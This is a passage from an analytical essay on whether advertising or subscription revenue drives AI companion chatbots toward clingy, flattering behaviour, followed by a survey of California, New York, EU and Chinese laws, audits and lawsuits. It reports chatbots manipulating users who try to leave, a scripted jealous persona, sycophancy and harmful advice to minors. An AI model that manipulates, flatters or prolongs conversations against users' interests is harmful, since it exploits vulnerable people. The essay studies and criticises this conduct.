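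Ani is the clearest exception to the idea that clingy companions come from advertising. Her jealousy also required no training on user signals, because xAI wrote it into the persona. The affection score gives people a reason to keep talking, even though each reply costs xAI money. The extra messages can still be profitable if the subscription is expensive. If computing costs $0.001 a reply, a thousand extra messages cost $1. With a $30 monthly fee, xAI recovers that dollar if the chance of renewal rises by a little over three percentage points. Ani's voice and animation would cost more, so the real threshold is probably higher.

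It is less certain that xAI made such a calculation. Musk has said he wants people to spend "unregretted" time on his social network X, but xAI doesn't appear to have published a metric for its companions. He has also predicted that companions will raise the birth rate, which suggests he wanted more than subscription revenue, or at least a better argument for building companions.

### Snap and Microsoft

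Snap, the owner of Snapchat, earns most of its revenue from advertising and lists daily active users and average revenue per user as key measures in its filings. It introduced its chatbot, My AI, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone two months later. Chief executive Evan Spiegel expected people to talk to AI every day, as they did to friends and family. Snap placed the chatbot at the top of each user's list of conversations, and at first only subscribers could remove it. Snap also told users it might use what they wrote to personalise ads.

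Snap had nearly the same incentives as Meta because it had a huge young audience, showed ads throughout its app and had a use for the data. But it built a chatbot that was more like an assistant, which suggested presents, recipes and places to go. Early critics complained more about the chatbot's poor judgment than about clinginess. A Washington Post columnist who posed as a teenager got advice from it on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Many users also resented having a chatbot they couldn't remove and gave the app one-star reviews.

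The example of Snap's My AI suggests that advertising on an incumbent platform doesn't by itself produce flirtatious companions. Snap had reasons to avoid romance because of both its advertisers and its young users, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. A company that wants people to open its app every day can also try to achieve this with a useful assistant.

Microsoft earns most of its money from business software and cloud computing. In August 2025 the head of its consumer AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, argued in an essay that developers should build AI for people without making it seem to be a person. In October he said that Microsoft would not provide simulated erotica. But he did not reject companionship altogether. That same month, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated face called Mico, which reacts to what users say.

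Microsoft loses little by refusing to offer erotica, because it doesn't depend on lonely customers and has business clients who might object. This fits the revenue argument. However, Microsoft also created XiaoIce, whose team openly optimised for the number of turns in a conversation, and Rijo notes that it didn't spin the business out until 2020. Microsoft already made most of its money from software when it built XiaoIce, so the contrast with Copilot owes more to who was in charge, and to what the world had learned about companions in between, than to any change in Microsoft's main source of revenue.

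### ChatGPT before and after advertising

OpenAI is the best case for a comparison over time, because it published how it judged ChatGPT's success before it sold any ads. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it wanted people to do what they came for and then get back to their lives, and that it cared more about this than about time spent or clicks. It also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It expected people to subscribe if ChatGPT helped them.

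Meta's breadth metric is similar to OpenAI's, but Meta's engineers also tried to increase how much each person used the characters, an aim OpenAI said it did not have. Even so, OpenAI's metric would not have distinguished a good assistant from a companion that someone couldn't do without.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the point in January, when the company announced that ads were coming. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," the company wrote. It promised to put users' trust and experience before revenue, and said that ads would never influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. Ads would appear only on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month.

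The test began on February 9. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. It excluded users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. The announcement used the same headings as the January principles, but the section on long-term value was now about helping people discover products. It omitted the pledge about time spent, including from its list of things that would "always remain true", which covered independent answers, private conversations and user control. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published in August, also referred to the principles without restating the pledge. Neither announcement withdrew it, and a company needn't repeat every promise in every announcement. But of OpenAI's promises about ads,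 this one matters most for companions, and outsiders can't check whether the company is keeping it.

The promise about answers is easier to build into the software. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one system writes the reply and another picks the ad, so a failure in the advertising system doesn't delay the reply. The advertising system finds possible ads by turning the conversation into search queries, and a language model trained for the purpose also reads the chat and picks out possible ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that this model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and that the system then runs an auction.

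This arrangement should prevent the favouritism that researchers produced by adding a line about sponsors to a flight-booking assistant's instructions. It does not cover how OpenAI chooses its next model. If the company tested two versions and released the one whose users clicked on more ads, advertising would influence how ChatGPT talks, even though no advertiser had changed an answer and the two systems remained separate. Only OpenAI's statements that it optimises answers for helpfulness, and does not optimise for time spent, rule this out.

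OpenAI has less reason to prolong conversations than its ad business might suggest, because by August advertisers in most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed for outcomes such as purchases. Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions* describes a rough test in which about one in five questions that opened a new conversation produced an ad, always related to the general topic. OpenAI can earn money from a person comparing tents but may earn nothing from someone who talks for three hours about a divorce. It also tries to keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" conversations, as *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports, and is working with outside firms on brand-suitability checks.

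OpenAI should earn no advertising revenue from its conversation with the woman who writes at one in the morning that she has nobody to talk to (*a* = 0 in the earlier formula), while each reply still costs *c*. The conversation could still have some value (*d*) because, where her settings allow it, OpenAI can use past chats to choose ads on another day. It also matters to OpenAI whether she comes back. OpenAI therefore has more incentive to become the service she uses for everything than to keep her up that night.

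### What has changed at OpenAI since the ads

ChatGPT advertising has grown quickly, reaching 89 countries by October 21, with more than 100,000 advertisers having run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A business with $1 billion a year in ad revenue and over a billion weekly users earns less than $1 per user per year, or about 8 cents a month, though many of those users saw no ads. That is close to what MiniMax earned per user from ads on its companion apps. For now, OpenAI earns far more from each subscriber than from each person who sees ads.

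OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It didn't define those metrics, and measuring trust is different from measuring the chatbot's behaviour. A chatbot that had become slightly more flattering might well score higher on trust. No public experiment seems to have compared how ChatGPT treated lonely users, or said goodbye, before and after ads began in February 2026. The best-known change in its behaviour, GPT-4o's sycophancy, happened ten months before the first ad.

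Advertising might help explain why OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT stalled, but the evidence is ambiguous. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT that December. After repeated delays, the plan had no launch date as of September 2026 and the existing restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). A company courting advertisers would have reason to drop such a plan, but OpenAI also needed a reliable way to keep minors out. Advertising can't explain the original restriction, because OpenAI had restricted erotica long before it sold ads.

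In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not supposed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user, according to Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. Elgan regards this as an admission that OpenAI knows how to switch off harmful behaviour and leaves it on for adults because it is profitable. OpenAI had also promised not to show ads to teenagers, which fits this view, but pressure from parents, regulators and courts to protect minors is enough to explain the stricter rules. The restrictions may also do less than OpenAI intended. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found the promised safeguards weren't working properly.

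### The cases side by side

| Product | Main revenue | Metric the company has described | Stated goal | What users or testers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye (MiniMax) | Ads, with a growing share from subscriptions | Time spent, turns and how long people remain users; later also a benchmark of errors | Stories that users shape, and a stable emotional connection | Talkie gave manipulative replies to 57% of goodbyes |
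| Ani (xAI) | Subscriptions | None published for companions | A jealous, devoted girlfriend, according to the extracted instructions | Explicit replies, even with the age set to 12 |
| Replika (Luka) | Subscriptions | None published; the founder proposes human flourishing | A caring companion | Distress when erotic role-play ended; manipulative replies to 31% of goodbyes |
| My AI (Snap) | Ads across the app | Daily active users and revenue per user, for the whole app | An AI to talk to every day | Bad advice to a supposed teenager; anger that it couldn't be removed |
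| Copilot (Microsoft) | Business software and cloud services | None published for companionship | AI that doesn't seem to be a person; no erotica | No comparable test |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Subscriptions, with ads since February 2026 | Whether people return; not time spent | Help people, who then get back to their lives | Flattery before ads; no public comparison since |

The prediction about sex fits the table best. The two products that have offered explicit role-play most openly, Ani and Replika, relied on subscriptions, while Snap and OpenAI kept it out of products that carried ads. Even this pattern has other explanations. Snap has many teenage users, and Microsoft refuses erotica although ads are a small part of its business. Meta, which sells more advertising than any of them, allowed adults romantic role-play but showed its ads elsewhere in its apps.

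The idea that ad-funded companies judge companions by how much people use them also holds for both Meta and MiniMax, but the practice doesn't clearly set them apart from companies with other revenue models. MiniMax used these metrics before it sold ads, and described A/B testing as normal in much of the industry. OpenAI tracked return visits when its consumer revenue came from subscriptions. Almost any software company tracks whether people come back, so a better test of the influence of ads is whether a company also tries to make each visit longer. OpenAI pledged not to do this when it had subscription revenue to protect, as the theory would predict, but it repeated the pledge as it prepared to introduce ads.

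Subscriptions clearly do not by themselves ensure that companions let people go. xAI wrote jealousy into a subscription product, and Replika responded to nearly a third of farewells with some kind of pressure. This is consistent with the theory, since a company that charges a flat fee can still profit from users' attachment.

### How much six companies can prove

The table can't isolate the effect of the revenue model because the companies differ in too many other ways. People come to Talkie for stories, to ChatGPT mostly for help and to Replika for a relationship, and the three chatbots would behave differently even if they all charged the same way. A company may also choose its revenue model to suit the product. If people will pay for a romantic companion but not for a homework helper, romantic companions will tend to have subscriptions even if subscriptions didn't cause companies to make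 them romantic.

Companies also copy one another. Meta's engineers cited Talkie and Replika as evidence of demand for social chatbots, so an ad-funded company may copy a feature that a subscription company invented, or the reverse. Copying makes products more alike and could hide a real effect of the revenue model.

The people in charge matter as well. Musk wanted Ani, Suleyman didn't want erotica, and Kuyda seems to have been torn about what her subscribers were buying. Mowshowitz argues that a company with a good reputation could sell companions that encourage people to make friends and go outside, and that many would choose them. Byrne Hobart, a writer he quotes, replies that users will leave for "the one who loves them just the way they are", and Mowshowitz concedes that some will. If Hobart is right, competition will gradually reduce the effect of founders' preferences, whatever their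 companies charge, but if Mowshowitz is right, that effect can last. Six products launched within a few years of one another are too little evidence to tell who is right.

The goodbye study measured the same behaviour in five apps, but five are too few to show whether revenue models affect it. Manipulative replies averaged 43% in the three apps that carried ads (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) and 29% in Replika and Character.AI, which apparently did not carry them at the time. The 14-point gap is in the direction expected under the revenue argument, but chance could easily have produced it, because the apps vary so much (standard deviation about 20 points) that the gap has a standard error of about 18 points. Researchers would need roughly 63 apps of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

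### A cleaner test

There are enough companion apps for a study of that size, and many small ones add an advertising network after launch. Researchers could hold the same scripted conversations with a few hundred apps every month, including a farewell, a confession of loneliness and a question about seeing friends. When an app introduced ads, they could compare its later replies with its earlier ones, and with those of apps that had not yet added ads. This would control for stable differences between companies, such as their founders and the type of character they offer. An app might also switch to a cheaper model when it adds ads, so the researchers would have to record such changes and look separately at apps that kept the same model.

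Comparing countries during ChatGPT's gradual introduction of ads would be a poor version of this test, even though users in some countries began to see ads months before others. OpenAI presumably trains its models for users everywhere, so if advertising influenced the training, replies would change at the same time in countries with and without ads. The comparison could show only whether OpenAI gave the model different instructions where it showed ads.

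A company or a well-funded laboratory could run an experiment to test whether the revenue model changes the chatbot. It would give several separate teams the same starting model, persona and budget, and randomly assign each team to earn money from ads, a flat fee or payment per message. Randomly varying how users of a single chatbot are charged wouldn't be enough, because the revenue model is supposed to influence the developer's choices. Each team would choose its own metrics and training signals and keep part of the profit. After six months, judges who didn't know how each team earned its money would compare the chatbots' replies, and the researchers would measure users' loneliness, sleep and contact with other people.

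The metric each team chose to maximise would be as informative as its finished chatbot. If the ad-funded teams chose time spent and the flat-fee teams did not, revenue would have influenced the choice. If all the teams chose daily use because it was easiest to measure, the chatbots' behaviour would be due more to habit than to advertising. A cheaper version of the experiment could replace the teams with an automated training process that maximises each of the three profit formulas on simulated users. That would show which behaviour each revenue model rewards, but not whether people running a company would pursue it.

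## Can law and liability change the incentive?

California and New York each have two laws on companion chatbots. Most of their provisions restrict what a chatbot may do or require companies to tell users something, and few affect how a company earns money or what it measures. The table groups these laws and the main European rules by what they regulate.

| Law | What it acts on | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 |
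|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | What users are told; replies about suicide | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York General Business Law, Article 47 | What users are told; replies about suicide | Everyone | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Behaviour, time limits and the use of chats for ads | Under-18s | Signed September 10, 2026; main duties start July 1, 2027 |
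| New York General Business Law, Article 48 | Behaviour and memory | Under-18s | Signed October 28, 2026; starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative behaviour | Everyone | In force since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 26 and 28 | Personal data used to choose ads | Everyone for sensitive data; minors for all profiling | In force since February 2024 |

### What users are told

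The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A company must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. It must also have a protocol that refers suicidal users to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

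The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) has a narrower definition, covering only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, efficiency or technical help, so it might not cover ChatGPT even when people use it as a friend. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* sets out a suicide protocol like California's. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to tell every user, adults included, that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation (no more than once a day) and every three hours after that.

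These rules would do little for the woman who writes to her companion at one in the morning. In New York she would see a notice that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows. In California she might not see one if the app is obviously an AI. She hasn't mentioned suicide, so neither state's protocol applies, and the company earns as much as before from keeping her up. A clear notice could matter more to someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was confused and had been assured by Meta's character that it was real.

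### The engagement limit that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 243 addressed the incentive more directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 243*, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The duty covered adults as well as children. That version also required regular outside audits and a yearly count of how often chatbots, rather than users, brought up suicide.

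The limit's literal wording would have covered the hint of "one more thing" that kept people longest in the goodbye experiments, and probably Meta's follow-up messages too. It might also have covered a companion's friendly question. The limit applied only to what the chatbot did with users, so it would not have stopped a company from training on user signals or choosing between versions by A/B test. But a company that had to prevent the covered behaviour would have had less reason to reward it in training.

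The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the limit on free-speech grounds. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces its argument that courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify stopping everyone, "especially adults", from using them in this way.

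The version that passed in September 2025 contained neither the limit nor the audits. Three days after the last major amendments, advocates withdrew their support in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), warning that the weakened bill would give parents a false sense of protection.

### What a chatbot may do with a child

Lawmakers returned to the subject in 2026 but limited the new rules to minors. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him information about methods. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

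The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) turns off push notifications and memory between conversations by default, and limits children to an hour per session and two hours a day with one company's chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. A chatbot that follows all these rules is close to a task assistant, so for children the law removes much of the companion product instead of changing the incentive behind it.

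The July draft of the law mentioned that incentive directly. It defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). It banned such replies if they were likely to impair the user's autonomy. Trade groups called the definition subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct. The final law forbids praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context.

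Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor would have needed records of how the company trained its model to prove purpose, and something like an A/B test to prove effect. Under the final wording, a transcript may be enough. The drawback is that the company no longer has to explain why its chatbot flatters users, and the search for that explanation might have exposed the metric behind the flattery.

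New York's law still refers to engagement. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors, including output that optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's own safety guardrails. This makes the company's own guardrails the standard, so the looser they are, the less this provision forbids. Under the standards Meta used until August 2025, a romantic conversation with a teenager might have passed this test, although other parts of the New York law would now forbid it.

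The rest of the list is stricter than California's and covers flattery, personal opinions, emotional appeals, unprompted questions about feelings, and any suggestion of a personal relationship. A chatbot also can't use personal matters that a child mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The law covers almost any conversational AI, so it closes the gap that Article 47 left for assistants. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the profits from it, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

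Some of these bans are very broad. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, said that several categories were undefined, which made it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended and prohibited behaviour began. A chatbot is probably allowed to ask a crying child what is wrong, because it is answering the child, but asking the next day whether things are better probably breaks the rule on memory.

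California's rules for children may also lapse for six months. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminders. The deletion appears to take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for laws signed in 2026, but the new protections don't start until July 1. Companies that also serve New York will have to follow that state's rules from January, but only for users there.

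### Manipulation rules in Europe and China

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act protects adults too. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that talked someone out of taking medication could meet that standard. One that kept a user chatting for three extra messages every night probably would not, unless a regulator could show that the delays added up to significant harm.

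Draft rules published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 would bar providers of human-like AI services from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companions would have to offer an easy way out and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also forbid them from obstructing users who want to leave, which is the behaviour De Freitas and colleagues measured.

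A ban on design goals addresses the revenue incentive more directly than a ban on particular replies, but it is harder to check because companies rarely write down that they want users to be dependent. MiniMax, whose Xingye app operates in China, says it aims for good stories and a stable emotional connection. A regulator would have to decide whether the company's preference for replies with a "hook" serves that aim or the banned aim of making users dependent. The rule on how chatbots respond when users try to leave is much easier to check, since an inspector can say goodbye a few hundred times and count the replies that break it.

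### Keeping chats out of advertising

Adam's Law acts on revenue directly by forbidding companies to target ads at children using personal information from their chats. Companies may still show labelled ads based on a child's age, approximate location, device, or a product interest the child expressed during the session, if they don't use these details to build a profile. The earlier formula for an advertising company's gain from one more message was *a* + *d* − *c*. The law reduces *d*, the message's value for ads elsewhere, to roughly zero, but leaves *a*, the revenue from ads in the chat, mostly intact.

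With the invented prices used earlier and the higher computing cost, losing *d* turns a $0.10 gain on 100 extra messages into a $0.10 loss. The law may also encourage companies to move ads into the conversation, where advertisers would have more reason to object to sexual or disturbing content.

A ban on using chats for ads would leave in place what may be a larger incentive for an incumbent platform. A companion that brings people back to Instagram's feed earns Meta money even if the company never uses anything from the chat. Under the ban, Meta would have less reason to make its characters ask about users' lives, but almost as much reason as it has now to keep people coming back.

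Another clause could restrict training on children's chats. Companies may use personal information from those chats only where necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety or security, or meet legal obligations. Training the next model on which replies kept children talking seems hard to justify on those grounds, though a company could argue that improving a product is part of maintaining it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for an explicit ban on training with children's conversations. The final law doesn't contain one, so a court may have to decide whether such training is allowed.

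In Europe, the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people on sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans all ads based on profiling for users the platform knows are minors. The topics Meta says it excludes from ad targeting closely follow the EU's list of sensitive data, so the two have similar gaps. An adult's remarks about anything else, such as a break-up, fall under general data protection law, which requires a legal basis such as consent. Italy has used that law against a companion chatbot, fining Replika €5 million in a case partly about age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

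If a law for adults covered only "intimate" chats, companies would have to analyse each conversation to decide whether it was intimate. A ban on using any companion chat to target ads elsewhere would be simpler to enforce and would require less reading of users' messages. Users who want ads based on their chats could opt back in.

### What companies measure

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm to children. The companies had 45 days to reply. The title of the resolution behind the orders, as reported in PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, mentions advertising alongside safety and data handling.

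The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so receiving one does not mean a company is accused of breaking the law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that the agency often takes years to publish such studies, and the FTC appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. The FTC has since confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. The agency declined to give details, so it is unclear whether companies' answers to the orders about companions prompted the investigation. Those answers could show whether managers chose a metric because of the revenue it would bring, which almost no public source shows.

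In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119, they asked the companies to separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety, and to tie leaders' and employees' performance measures to safety outcomes "instead of just user growth or revenue". This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to avoid strong rewards for measurable work when unmeasured work matters. The letter had no legal force, and the final versions of the California and New York laws don't require either change.

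California brought back the audits it dropped from SB 243. Under Adam's Law, an outside auditor must examine a company's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include Character.AI and Chai, are exempt until 2032. Meta and OpenAI are far above that threshold. The full reports stay confidential, but companies must publish a summary.

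The auditors must examine policies, protective measures and internal controls, but the law doesn't require them to examine what a company rewards in training. To audit training objectives, they would request the weight given to each reward, the metrics used to compare versions, and records of any launch that went ahead over the objections of safety staff. Some such records exist, since Meta has published the weights it tested for users' heart reactions and the engagement results it used to judge its characters.

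TechNet, a trade group, argues that outside audits are expensive, expose proprietary information and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. Some evidence supports the last point. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot that gave harmful advice to a few susceptible users looked normal on standard tests. An auditor who read only the training records would also have missed the jealousy that xAI wrote into Ani's instructions. The most useful audit would therefore compare the company's records with tests of the finished companion, including how it behaves in long conversations and when users say goodbye.

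### Limits, charges and a duty of care

A legislature could also make time spent less profitable. California's two-hour limit does this for children, because a company can't gain from a third hour of use if its product has to block it. Children could reach the limit often, since Character.AI's users averaged about two hours a day, although that figure covers all ages. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's app. It also doesn't affect how many days people use a product, which Meta tried to increase. The default ban on push notifications does more to limit that number.

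A charge on each message would weaken the incentive to seek extra messages from adults without banning anything. In the earlier example, where a reply costs $0.001 and earns $0.002 in ads, a charge of $0.001 would cancel the advertising company's profit from extra messages. At the same cost per reply, a company that earns $0.01 per message from users would still profit until the charge reached $0.009. For a $10 subscription, the $0.001 charge would double the rise in the renewal rate needed to justify 100 extra messages, from one percentage point to two.

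The charge would be the same for a conversation that helps someone through a bad night as for one that keeps them awake. Companies could avoid part of it by writing fewer, longer replies, or pass it on to users, some of whom have little money and nobody else to talk to. Companies pursuing growth may also tolerate the charge for years. According to its accounts, Character.AI already spent far more on answering queries than it earned from ads, which is much like paying a charge, yet people continued to use it heavily.

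A general duty of care would instead leave companies to work out which behaviours cause harm. One draft of SB 1119 required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors (version history, CalMatters, 2026). The final law has no such duty, but it requires companies to assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and follow its list of specific rules.

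A duty of care can cover tactics that lawmakers didn't foresee and a list would miss. For example, a companion's hint that it has one more thing to say isn't flattery, an emotional appeal or a claim to be human, and a company could argue that it doesn't discourage breaks. But a company can't easily know in advance what a duty of care requires. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made this objection even to the bill's definition of emotional harm, because children differ so much in age and resilience.

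### Lawsuits against Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI

New Mexico's $942 million judgment against Meta is the largest court result in this area, but the case was about child safety on Facebook and Instagram, so the sum doesn't measure harm done by chatbots. For companion chatbots, the main results were the ban on romantic and sexualised chats with minors and the release of Meta's internal messages. The judgment equals less than two days of Meta's 2025 revenue, but New Mexico has only about 2.1 million people. At the same amount per head, a judgment covering the whole United States would be roughly $150 billion.

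The prospect of further judgments may help explain why Meta settled with other states in August 2026. The settlement concerned teenagers and social media, and did not establish that the allegations were true. It matters for companion chatbots mainly as a model for later cases, including those against OpenAI.

The suits against Character.AI directly concern companion chatbots, but they have produced few findings. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026 under consumer protection law, accusing it of exposing children to harm. In May, Rijo reports, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. In an earlier case, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the family's claims on free-speech grounds and let them proceed under product liability law. The parties then settled, so no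 jury decided whether the design was defective or caused his death.

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency.

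No court has ruled on these allegations. The claim about engagement will be difficult to prove from ChatGPT's behaviour alone, because OpenAI attributes the worst episode, in April 2025, to a training mistake, and Cheng and Reshidi's model shows how a company could produce a sycophantic chatbot without wanting more engagement. The states would have a stronger case if they obtained internal messages showing that staff knowingly accepted flattery because it kept people using ChatGPT. The claim about safety promises may be easier to win, but a company that lost could change its marketing and leave the chatbot as it is.

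### Speech, privacy and adult choice

American courts haven't settled how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's words. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that AI has no speech rights of its own but that restricting it may violate people's rights. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a human, makes the choices. The scholar Eugene Volokh and his co-authors add that people who carefully craft a model's words can still speak through it.

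If courts follow this reasoning, the law may treat two equally clingy companions differently, depending on whether a person wrote the clinginess or the model learned it. Someone at xAI wrote Ani's jealousy, so the company would have a good argument that it is protected expression, like a novelist's character. That argument would be weaker for a habit that a model picked up because it kept users typing. A state might therefore find it easier to restrict habits learned through engagement training than a scripted persona, although adult users could still claim a right to hear either one.

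Limits on the use of data for advertising don't restrict conversations, but they can still be challenged on First Amendment grounds. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. The privacy argument for a law on companion chats would be stronger, because the law would protect what people confide about themselves.

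To protect minors, companies must find out which users are minors. New York won't let a company rely on a user's own claim to be an adult. The company must offer a choice of methods, including at least one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and must delete the data afterwards. California relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device, which a parent can set up. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the children's version, so some adults may lose features they want.

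In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification, content limits and blanket bans, which she considers failed ideas borrowed from social media regulation. She prefers parental controls, transparency and narrower safeguards, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws. Parental controls help most when parents have the time and knowledge to use them, which is a reason to make the protective setting the default, as California does.

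Defaults could also address part of the objection about adult choice. A law could require companies to turn off proactive messages and the use of chats for advertising by default, but let adults turn them on. The woman who writes at one in the morning could still ask for a companion that messages her first, but the company couldn't start messaging her just because its tests showed that she would answer. Such a law would restrict adults less than the engagement limit in the early version of SB 243, and would still make it harder to profit from people who never chose these features.

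Enforcement would still be uneven. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. By the earlier estimate, twelve extra minutes a day on Meta's feed would be worth about $59 per American user a year, so the full penalty would cancel the gain if the chance of paying it were more than about 1 in 85. A penalty of that size can change what a rich company does. It is less likely to deter the makers of the thousands of small companion apps, whom prosecutors may never notice, or a bankrupt company like Character.AI, which is unlikely to be able to pay a large fine.
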